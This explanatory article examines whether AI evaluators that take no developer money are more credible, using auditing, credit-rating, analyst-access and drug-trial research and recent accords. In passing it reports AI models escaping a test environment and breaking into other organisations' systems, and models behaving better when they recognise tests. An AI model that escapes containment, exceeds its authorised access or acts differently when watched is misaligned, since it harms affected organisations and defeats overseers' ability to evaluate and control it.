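# Credibility of AI evaluators who take no revenue from the developers they assess

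## What it means for an evaluator to take no money from developers

AI evaluators are organisations that test advanced AI models built by others, or examine how the companies that build them, called developers, handle safety. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Evaluators are few and mostly small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for the field with authors from more than twenty organisations, estimates that a few hundred people do this work full-time, most of them in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Some evaluators refuse payment from the developers they assess because they worry that it will bias their findings, and that readers will discount the findings even if it doesn't.

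### From request to report

Evaluations usually take place around the release of a new model. The developer gives outside testers access to the model for an agreed period before the public can use it. The testers give it questions or staged situations and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, for instance whether it could help someone break into a network or build a biological weapon. Others look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying. The developer may then add safeguards, test again or postpone the release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), developers often mention the results in a system card, the document they publish with a new model to describe its tests and risks, and some evaluators also post full reports on their own websites.

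A developer can control how much time an evaluator gets, whoever pays the evaluator's staff. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. It then published these facts in a disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation, with questions about conflicts of interest. Under the standard's guidance, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Such rushes are common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

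An evaluator with no financial interest of any kind can still produce wrong findings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make results meaningful outside the settings in which testers obtained them. Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them.

### Evaluations and audits

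Evaluation and auditing are different jobs, though newspapers use "evaluator" and "auditor" almost interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is narrower and more demanding. The auditor examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure other people that the claims are true or that the organisation meets a standard. SecureBio's biology test was an evaluation of a model. An auditor might start from a company's promise to monitor its own AI agents for hacking, then examine the logs, staff and internal rules to find out whether the monitoring happens. The auditor needs a great deal of non-public information and a promise specific enough to check. Brundage and colleagues find that developers' safety claims are often too vague, which is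 part of why most outside work so far has been evaluation.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit and the most prominent independent evaluator, early on corrected people who took its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for audits. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a decision to release. Its testers never had the final version of GPT-4.

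The difference between an audit and a test matters when a developer pays the evaluator, because investors, customers or officials may rely on an audit's conclusion without seeing the evidence. A favourable audit is therefore worth a lot to the company that receives it. A test score is worth less, but a generous tester can still help the company by choosing easier tests or by not trying very hard to draw out what the model can do.

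### Conflict of interest, and two kinds of independence

Much of the vocabulary for discussing paid judgment comes from medicine, where the subject has been argued over for decades. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, a 1993 article by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, set out the standard account. It distinguishes the primary interest, which is the purpose of a professional's work, such as the welfare of a patient or the soundness of a piece of research, from secondary interests, which are anything else the professional stands to gain, chiefly money but also advancement, recognition or a favour to a friend. Secondary interests are mostly legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. For an AI evaluator, the primary interest is an accurate finding, and the obvious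 secondary interest is winning the next contract.

On this account, a conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, explained that a person can therefore have a conflict and still decide every case correctly. An evaluator that takes a developer's fee has a conflict of interest from the day the contract starts, whatever it later finds, and saying so does not accuse it of bias.

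People who are told they have a conflict of interest tend to answer that others should judge their work and ignore their income. Thompson replied that most people affected by a professional decision cannot judge its quality, and that the experts who can may only be able to do so after the harm is done. Thompson also argued that outsiders cannot reliably work out motives, since decision-makers do not always know their own. Both replies apply to AI with some force. A reader of SecureBio's report cannot repeat its tests, which were run on a model that was still unreleased, and so has to decide whether to trust the people who ran them.

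According to Thompson, a conflict of interest is more likely to lead to undue influence when the gain is large relative to the recipient's usual income, when the relationship is long and close, and when the professional has more latitude. The potential harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent reviews the work. By these criteria, a paid AI evaluator has a fairly serious conflict of interest. A fee that a developer would hardly notice could be a large part of a small nonprofit's budget. The same few developers return with every new model, evaluation methods are unsettled, and few people independently review evaluators' work. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. They doubt that such a low limit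 would work in AI, because evaluators have so few developers to draw income from.

Thompson listed three remedies for a conflict of interest, which institutions usually combine: disclosing it, managing it (for example, by having an independent body oversee the work) and prohibiting it. An evaluator that refuses revenue from developers has imposed the prohibition on itself.

Financial auditors also distinguish independence in fact, which means that the auditor's judgment is free of influence, from independence in appearance, which means that an informed outsider would believe that it is. These correspond to the two purposes Thompson gave for conflict-of-interest rules, which are to protect the integrity of professional judgment and to sustain public confidence in it. Either kind of independence can exist without the other. A scrupulous evaluator paid by a developer may report everything it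 finds and still not be believed, and an evaluator with no visible ties may be trusted more than its work deserves.

Thompson disliked rules against "even the appearance of a conflict of interest". Every conflict, he argued, depends on how things look to people who cannot see the decision-maker's motives, so contrasting real with apparent conflicts wrongly suggests that nothing is wrong until someone gives in. Loose talk of appearances also lets badly informed critics cast suspicion on proper conduct. His own test was what reasonable people would conclude from the relevant public facts. It is sensible to judge independence in appearance the same way, since no evaluator would pass a test that required nobody to be suspicious.

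### Who can pay, and what a refusal covers

The money for an evaluation can come from several places.

- The assessed developer can pay the evaluator directly, as financial auditors' clients do.
- A pool of developers can pay, through a levy for instance, with a body that no single company controls handing out the money.
- Philanthropists can pay; their gifts and developers' fees are the main sources of evaluators' income today.
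- A government can pay, either by running its own institute, as Britain does with the AI Security Institute, or by funding outside evaluators.
- Insurers can pay, since an insurer that covers a developer's risks loses money if it misjudges them.

Brundage and colleagues expect insurers and regulators to want accuracy more than the assessed company does. But they concede that there is little evidence on how well these alternatives to developer payment work, and they do not yet recommend any.

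Evaluators that take no money from developers can still receive in-kind support, meaning help other than money, such as early access to models, computing credits and free use of products. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, yet it has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR reported. An evaluator with enough donor funding could pay for its own computing, but only the developer can grant the access needed to test unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues see pressure here even when no fee is paid, because an assessor who hopes to see the next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one.

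A rule against taking revenue from developers does not cover personal ties to them. The field is small, and people move around in it. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Many of the people best qualified to assess developers own shares in one. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Thompson's account explains why so many rules cover only revenue. He thought that money is no more corrupting than friendship or ambition, but is easier to count and so easier to regulate fairly. An outsider can check a nonprofit's accounts for a developer's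 fee, but has no comparable way to check for friendships.

### The White House accord

Until the summer of 2026, few people outside the field cared who paid evaluators. Then AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

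Six days later Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, and said it would pay for the work itself because the matter was urgent. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company conceded that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and said it thought the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, so its financial ties to Anthropic go beyond the evaluation fee.

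On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers called for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators in a published letter. According to AFP, their minimum conditions were that developers should not own or govern the evaluator, that the two should have no other significant business together, and that no payment should depend on the findings. These conditions would still let an evaluator charge the developer for its work, so they are less strict than those METR already imposes on itself.

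On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, have an independent committee of the board oversee both, and work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the signatories did not settle who would choose the auditors or what standards they would apply. They also did not settle who would pay the auditors, which is the central issue in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping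 into the spotlight* (2026). "It's not just a matter of not getting paid," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC. An auditor also has to consider whether it will lose business after an unfavourable report.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in early December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 but set no deadline for the auditor to finish. Hiring an auditor does not necessarily mean paying one, though the word "hire" suggests a fee. OpenAI had already signed agreements in November with four outside assessors, including METR.

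Developers are now choosing their evaluators while the question of payment is still open, and some of the candidates refuse developers' money. That refusal could make an evaluator's findings more accurate, more believed, both or neither. Money might plausibly affect two kinds of inaccuracy. One is false clearance, where a report finds no serious problem although one exists. The other is suppression, where the evaluator finds the problem but omits it or softens it. Belief depends on the reader as well as the evaluator. Sacks doubted METR although it takes no developer's money, and Eastland writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials distrusted the leading evaluators over their ideological leanings. Accuracy and belief therefore have to be measured separately, since a survey in which people put more faith in evaluators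 who take no developer money would not show whether those evaluators miss fewer problems.

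## Theory: how payment and access change what a report is worth

A developer's money could distort an evaluator's report in three ways. The evaluator may withhold bad news because it wants the next contract. The developer may choose an evaluator that would have been lenient anyway. Or the evaluator's staff may sincerely come to believe that the model is safer than it is. Scholars of financial auditing have studied these problems for much longer than anyone in AI, because American law has required listed companies to hire outside auditors at their own expense since the 1930s. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) sets out the main arguments. It was published a few years after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which led to the collapse of its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

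### Fear of losing the client

A company's managers choose its auditor and can replace it. According to research that Moore and colleagues review, companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so an auditor has a reason to avoid writing one even if no manager threatens it. The temptation is greater if the auditor has priced the first job low in the hope of more profitable work later. It is also greater for individuals than for firms, because a large firm can afford to lose a client, but the partner who handles that client may have built a career on the account.

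The usual reply is that an evaluator caught covering for a client would lose its reputation, and its other clients with it. Brundage and colleagues rely on this argument when they write that auditors' reputations rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their assessments. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) helps to show when the reply holds, using a mathematical model of credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. In the model, an agency gets an imperfect signal of whether a bond is good or bad and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. If a highly rated bond later defaults, the agency's reputation suffers. So an agency that has seen a bad signal weighs the fee for calling the bond good against the damage from a default, multiplied by the chance of default. Inflated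 ratings become more likely when defaults are rare, when many investors take ratings at face value, or when the issuer brings repeat business.

Reputation probably restrains AI evaluators less than it restrains rating agencies. A default is public and undisputed, whereas a dangerous ability that an evaluator missed may never come to light. If it does, the developer may well have changed the model or its safeguards since the test, so the evaluator can say that it examined something else. Evaluators also have to please both readers, who want rigor, and the developers who hand out the contracts, who may prefer someone easy to work with.

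Moore and colleagues doubt that even the threat of lawsuits is enough to keep accountants honest, because the penalties are distant and uncertain while the rewards of pleasing a client are immediate. But they admit that the evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse is only indirect.

### Picking a lenient evaluator

Selection can bias the published record even if every evaluator is honest. Some evaluators are more lenient than others, and a developer free to choose among them can hire the one most likely to approve, without interfering in its work.

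Lawmakers may soon write developers' freedom to choose their evaluators into law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed "independent verification organizations". AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under this and similar schemes, developers would typically both select and pay the bodies that certify them. A licence can keep out incompetent evaluators, but a developer could still choose a competent one for its leniency.

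Changing the terms of payment solves only part of this problem. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies under which issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating turned out to be. In the model that Bolton and colleagues built, upfront payment removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but the issuer can still ask several agencies and publish only the best rating. They conclude that every rating an issuer asks for would have to be made public. They also find that a market with one agency can work better than a market with two, because an issuer disappointed by one agency can go to the other. The AI researchers who demanded in September that no payment should depend on an evaluator's findings were asking for something like Cuomo's upfront fee. Their condition would not stop a developer from hiring several evaluators and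 publishing only the most favorable report.

Developers do not always want lenient evaluations. Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming findings about what a model can do may suit its developer, since a model that could plan a cyberattack is evidently capable. Developers can encourage such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in system cards. The published record could therefore overrepresent dangers that make a model look impressive and underrepresent embarrassing ones, such as a safeguard that doesn't work.

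### Sincere misjudgment

Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is the exception. In their theory of "moral seduction", the pressure on professionals to slant their conclusions builds too gradually for them to notice. They imagine an auditor who lets a client use an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. A year later the client goes slightly further, and the auditor allows that too, because objecting would mean having to explain the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor endorses a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year the auditor and the client are covering it up together. An AI evaluator that assesses each new model from the same developer could gradually lower its standards in a similar way, for instance by accepting a weak test once and then having to defend it.

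Accounting rules leave much to judgment, and an auditor usually has to accept or reject a figure that the client has proposed. People accept someone else's biased proposal more readily than they make one of their own. An AI evaluator who reviews a developer's own account of its risks is in much the same position.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested part of this theory on 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor judged five hypothetical cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those working for the investor. The gap is modest, but the clients were hypothetical and paid no fee.

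The same researchers then tried to separate the effect of payment from that of the relationship with a client. Volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company, then privately estimated its value, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, so they seem to have believed the case they had been making. Agents on a fixed fee gained nothing by favouring their side but did so anyway, and the type of pay made no significant difference. With only 56 agents across six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of pay, so it is poor evidence that money is harmless. It is still decent evidence that people take their client's side without a financial reason to.

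Unconscious bias limits what an evaluator can achieve by refusing fees. The evaluator no longer has a contract to lose, but its staff may still work closely with a developer's staff for weeks, come to like them, and hope to join them one day. Stiffer penalties don't help much either, because people who believe their own reports don't expect to be punished for them. Such bias is also hard to prove. Moore and colleagues describe American regulators looking in 2000 for a "smoking gun", such as an email in which an auditor admitted to bending a judgment for a client. Auditors who are unaware of their bias would not write such an email.

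### What a clean report is worth

When an evaluator reports no serious problems, a reader cannot tell whether there were none, the evaluator missed them, or the evaluator found them and kept quiet. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that auditors "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach", as quoted in *Measuring Audit Quality* by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng. In AI evaluation, limited access mainly reduces the chance of discovery, and dependence on the developer mainly reduces the chance of an honest report. An evaluator may have to accept more of one problem to avoid the other.

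In this example with invented numbers, 20 per cent of new models have a serious problem, and evaluators never raise a false alarm. Evaluator A takes the developer's money and has deep access. It finds 80 per cent of the problems but suppresses a quarter of those it finds. Evaluator B takes no money and has limited access, so it finds 40 per cent of the problems, but it reports them all. Evaluator C takes no money but has the same deep access as A. It finds 80 per cent of the problems and reports them all.

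Suppose each evaluator assesses 1,000 models, of which 200 have a problem. A finds 160 of the 200 and reports 120. The other 80 models with problems get clean reports, as do the 800 without. Of A's 880 clean reports, 80 are false clearances, so a model with a clean report from A has a 9.1 per cent chance (80/880) of having a problem. The table gives the same calculation for all three evaluators.

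| Evaluator | Problems found | Problems reported | False clearances | All clean reports | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: paid, deep access | 160 | 120 | 80 | 880 | 9.1% |
| B: unpaid, thin access | 80 | 80 | 120 | 920 | 13.0% |
| C: unpaid, deep access | 160 | 160 | 40 | 840 | 4.8% |

Before the evaluation, the chance of a problem is p. The evaluator finds a share d of problems and suppresses a share s of its findings, so the share of problems that reaches the reader is r = d(1 − s). Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, then gives the chance of a problem after a clean report as p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

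With these numbers, a reader learns more from the paid evaluator than from the unpaid one with thin access, even though the paid one hides a quarter of what it finds. Evaluators therefore shouldn't be ranked by their funding alone. But A's lead depends on how much it suppresses. At 50 per cent, A reports 80 problems, the same number as B. If A suppressed everything, the chance of a problem after a clean report would stay at 20 per cent. Sincere misjudgment would instead reduce the number of problems A finds, because staff who convince themselves that a problem isn't real have nothing to suppress. If it cut the share of problems A finds from 80 to 60 per cent, with a quarter still suppressed, the chance of a problem after a clean report would be 12.1 per cent, nearly as bad as with B.

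All of this assumes that readers know the suppression rate, but they usually have to guess it. Depending on that rate, a clean report from A could leave the chance of a problem anywhere between 4.8 and 20 per cent. If A suppresses nothing but readers expect it to hide half of what it finds, they will take a clean report to leave a 13 per cent chance of a problem when the true figure is 4.8. This gap between independence in fact and independence in appearance gives even a scrupulous evaluator a reason to turn down developers' money.

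Shopping for a clean report can do as much damage as suppression. Suppose a developer privately asks two evaluators as good as C for reports, and publishes one clean report if it gets one. Each evaluator catches 80 per cent of problems. If they make their mistakes independently, both catch the same problem only 64 per cent of the time, so 72 of the 200 faulty models get at least one clean report. The chance of a problem after a published clean report rises from 4.8 to 8.3 per cent. With three evaluators, it rises to 10.9 per cent, which is worse than A, although nobody has taken any money or hidden anything from the developer. If the rules forced the developer to publish the first two reports, the chance of a problem after two clean ones would be about 1 per cent.

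People who distrust unpaid evaluators are often thinking of false alarms. Donors and staff who worry a great deal about AI might see dangers that aren't there. If C wrongly reported a problem in a tenth of the sound models, it would issue 160 true alarms and 80 false ones, so any given alarm would have a one-in-three chance of being mistaken. An alarm from an evaluator paid by the developer is harder to dismiss, because that evaluator had a financial reason to stay silent.

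The example also leaves out what happens in private. An evaluator that softens its public report may still tell the developer everything, and the developer may fix the problem. That would make the model safer, but the report's readers couldn't know that.

B could close much of the gap with better resources. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that more data or computing power can allow important audits even when a company resists giving access to its model. If extra resources raised B's detection rate from 40 to 60 per cent, its clean reports would be worth exactly as much as A's. Arrangements like C's already exist. In March 2026 a member of METR's staff spent three weeks testing part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments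 for Frontier AI*, 2026). METR takes no fee for such work, but it could do this testing only because Anthropic gave it access.

### Access as a form of payment

Only the developer can grant access to its unreleased models and internal records. If it can also withdraw that access after a bad report, it can punish an evaluator it has never paid. In the example, C can then either report everything, lose its access and end up in B's position, or start suppressing findings and end up in A's position without the fee.

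Stock market analysts are a reasonably close parallel. They publish recommendations to buy or sell a company's shares without being paid by the company, although the banks that employ them often want its business. The company can still give analysts information by returning their calls, meeting with them and answering their questions. Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto examined roughly 20,000 recommendations from 1993 to 2002 to see whether companies gave less information to analysts who rated them poorly. They could not observe private conversations, so they looked at how accurately each analyst forecast the company's earnings afterwards. Analysts who had downgraded a company improved less, relative to their peers, than analysts who had upgraded it. The natural explanation, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006), is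 that managers gave less information to the analysts who had downgraded their companies.

In October 2000 a new American rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, barred companies from giving important information to selected analysts. Chen and Matsumoto found no statistical evidence of the punishment after that date. But companies still decided who could speak on their earnings calls, the public calls on which managers discuss results. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls*, studied transcripts from after the rule and found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to be allowed to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a company got fewer chances, unless they were prestigious. *Playing Favorites* reports that in April 2007 the packaging company Sealed Air let only a few of its 11 analysts take part in a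 call, and those few had rated its shares particularly highly. So a rule about access can work, but it has to cover every form of access that a company can ration.

AI developers have plenty of discretion of this kind. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer agrees to one or commissions and pays for one, and that the developer controls the terms either way. They conclude that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Researchers who work without an invitation are worse off. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies and found that well-intentioned researchers had to wait for approval from unresponsive access programmes or risk losing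 their accounts for breaking the rules.

None of this proves that a developer has cut off an evaluator for a critical report. But even if this rarely happens, an evaluator that can imagine being cut off will take care to avoid it. Mayew's finding about prestige suggests that a famous evaluator should have less to fear than an obscure one, since dropping it would attract attention. Yet even METR, the best known of these evaluators, acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good working relationships affected some of its judgment calls. METR also keeps free use of several developers' models between assessments, as its founder Barnes notes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, a series of forum posts.

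An evaluator can't refuse access and still do the work, so the remedy has to lie in the terms of access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators and developers agree on access rights before an assessment begins. The developer would then have to provide any further information the evaluator requested unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share. Such an agreement makes it harder for the developer to punish an evaluator during an assessment. It does less to protect the evaluator's chances of being invited back, unless it also covers future models or someone other than the developer makes that decision.

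### Four questions for any arrangement

Who can stop an evaluator's funding matters more than where the funding comes from. Developers could pay into a common fund without having power over any particular evaluator if an independent body handed out the grants. An evaluator that lives on donations is independent of developers but still depends on its donors. Anthropic can stop both Accenture's evaluation fee and the separate business Accenture gets from promoting Anthropic's tools.

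Refusing fees does not stop a developer from choosing who evaluates it. The developer can invite the unpaid evaluator it expects to be most lenient, or invite several and publicize the most favorable report. An account of who chooses the evaluator should therefore also cover who decides which reports the public sees.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on it if the developer could respond to a damaging report by refusing to share its next model, without owing anyone an explanation.

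When there is an agreed way to tell whether a finding was right, outsiders can catch an evaluator that shades its results, and reputation starts to work as its defenders hope. Researchers who studied factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat could measure the pollution again and compare it with what the auditors had written. Some AI findings allow a similar check. If an evaluator reports that a model failed to break into a test network, another team with the same model and network can try again. A finding that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive is much harder to check, because experts don't agree on what test would settle it. Outsiders can't tell whether an error in such a finding is an honest mistake or a suppressed problem, so readers have very little basis for guessing how much an evaluator suppresses.

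## Experiments: changing who pays, and telling readers who paid

To measure how much auditors hide for the companies that pay them, researchers need to know what an honest audit would have found, but they rarely have that information. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the main exception, a two-year experiment on audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

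### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarati factories that are likely to pollute heavily have had to send the state regulator an audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times over the year, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and writes up the readings. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that should have cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, which means many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

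The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers picked 233 at random to move to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. Towards the end, the colleges also took measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning their auditors.

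The ordinary auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit for suspended particles, the dust and soot in chimney gas, but on those last visits the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which makes sense if the auditors were writing down a safe-looking number without measuring anything. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

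Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but didn't disappear. Auditors still placed 39 per cent of their particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine of them in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was working under the new rules. So the improvement can't have come only from honest firms volunteering for the new system. Firms that were willing to mislead the regulator on behalf of a client reported more truthfully when the terms changed. (When the researchers also compared each firm's readings with the colleges' measurements, the estimate pointed the same way but was too imprecise to settle the matter.)

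The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Nearly all of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which also faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Truthful audits seem to have changed behaviour only where a bad result was likely to bring a heavy penalty.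 An AI developer that faces no penalty for a bad evaluation has less reason to react than those factories did.

### How much of this was the payer?

The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid, whether anybody checked the readings and, later, whether auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The researchers had too few factories to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If a central fund pays but the factory still chooses, the factory can look for a lenient auditor. An auditor who gets a higher fee but is never checked can simply keep the extra money, or take a side payment from the factory as well.

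Two findings suggest that checking was one of the changes that mattered. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when the accuracy bonuses began, with no similar jump elsewhere. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after the colleges had visited one of their clients, although the factory was still choosing and paying them. Neither comparison was randomised, and the researchers call the second result tentative. If it is right, a real chance of getting caught makes even an auditor paid by the client more honest. The Gujarat data don't show what a new payer would have achieved alone. Researchers have since begun to separate choosing from paying in the laboratory, as *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* does for audits of suppliers' social responsibility.

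An AI evaluator that refuses developers' fees has adopted only one part of the Gujarat package. The developer usually still decides whom to invite, nobody repeats a fifth of the tests unannounced, and nobody pays a bonus for accuracy. Refusing fees may even work against another part of the package, the higher pay. The Gujarat auditors who became more honest were also getting nearly twice the usual fee, enough to do the measurements properly. An evaluator that turns away the richest potential customers in its field may have less money for its own tests. Pooled funding for AI evaluation would come closer to the Gujarat experiment if developers also lost the power to choose their evaluators.

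I would not expect the 80 per cent figure to carry over in any case.

The old system in Gujarat was close to open fraud: factories bought cheap certificates from people who often hadn't measured anything. AI evaluators publish their methods under their own names, and any slanting of their results is probably subtler. The colleges could also check the readings with an instrument, but no instrument measures a model's tendency to deceive.

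### Telling doctors who paid for a trial

The Gujarat experiment concerned what auditors report. Most of the experiments on whether readers believe a report come from medicine, where journals routinely name a trial's funders.

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 took part. *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a post on the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, explains the design. Each doctor read three summaries, about drugs with made-up names such as "lampytinib". The trials had high, medium or low rigour, depending on factors such as size, length and how many patients dropped out. The researchers separately varied the funder. Some summaries named a large drug company,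 some named the American government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and some named no funder.

The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, and were most willing to prescribe drugs that had done well in rigorous trials. But when two trials were equally rigorous, they had less confidence in the one with company funding and were less willing to prescribe its drug, even when the trials were large and well designed. They trusted NIH-funded trials most. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard, this worried the researchers, who thought a trial's credibility should depend more on its methods than on its funder.

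The experiment can't show whether the doctors were wrong, because the drugs didn't exist and so there were no true results to check their judgments against. NEJM's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, sided with the researchers and wrote that doctors should go by the quality of the full study report. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary on the journal's website, took the doctors' side. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, leave out side effects, or switch to whichever outcome looks best, and the trial will still look rigorous in a summary. It can also leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

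That seems to justify some discount, but it doesn't establish how large the discount should be. The Incidental Economist argues that doubting company trials more is rational if hidden problems are more common in them, but that a list of scandals doesn't show how much more common they are. Readers of AI evaluations are in a similar position, because they can judge the tests in a report but not the tests that the evaluator quietly dropped.

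A more practical reason to be careful with the result is that the doctors knew the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures. Some of them may have shown the scepticism they thought a good doctor should show.

Two later experiments kept their purpose from the participants, and neither found clear evidence that readers discounted company-funded research. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, drawn from 75 real company-funded trials with favourable results. They disguised the names of the drugs and researchers. On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence in the conclusions was 3.6 when the summary left out the funder, 3.8 when it named the company, and 3.2 when it also listed the researchers' own financial ties. None of these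 differences was statistically significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, and the data are compatible with a drop of 1.3 points when readers see both the funder and the researchers' ties.

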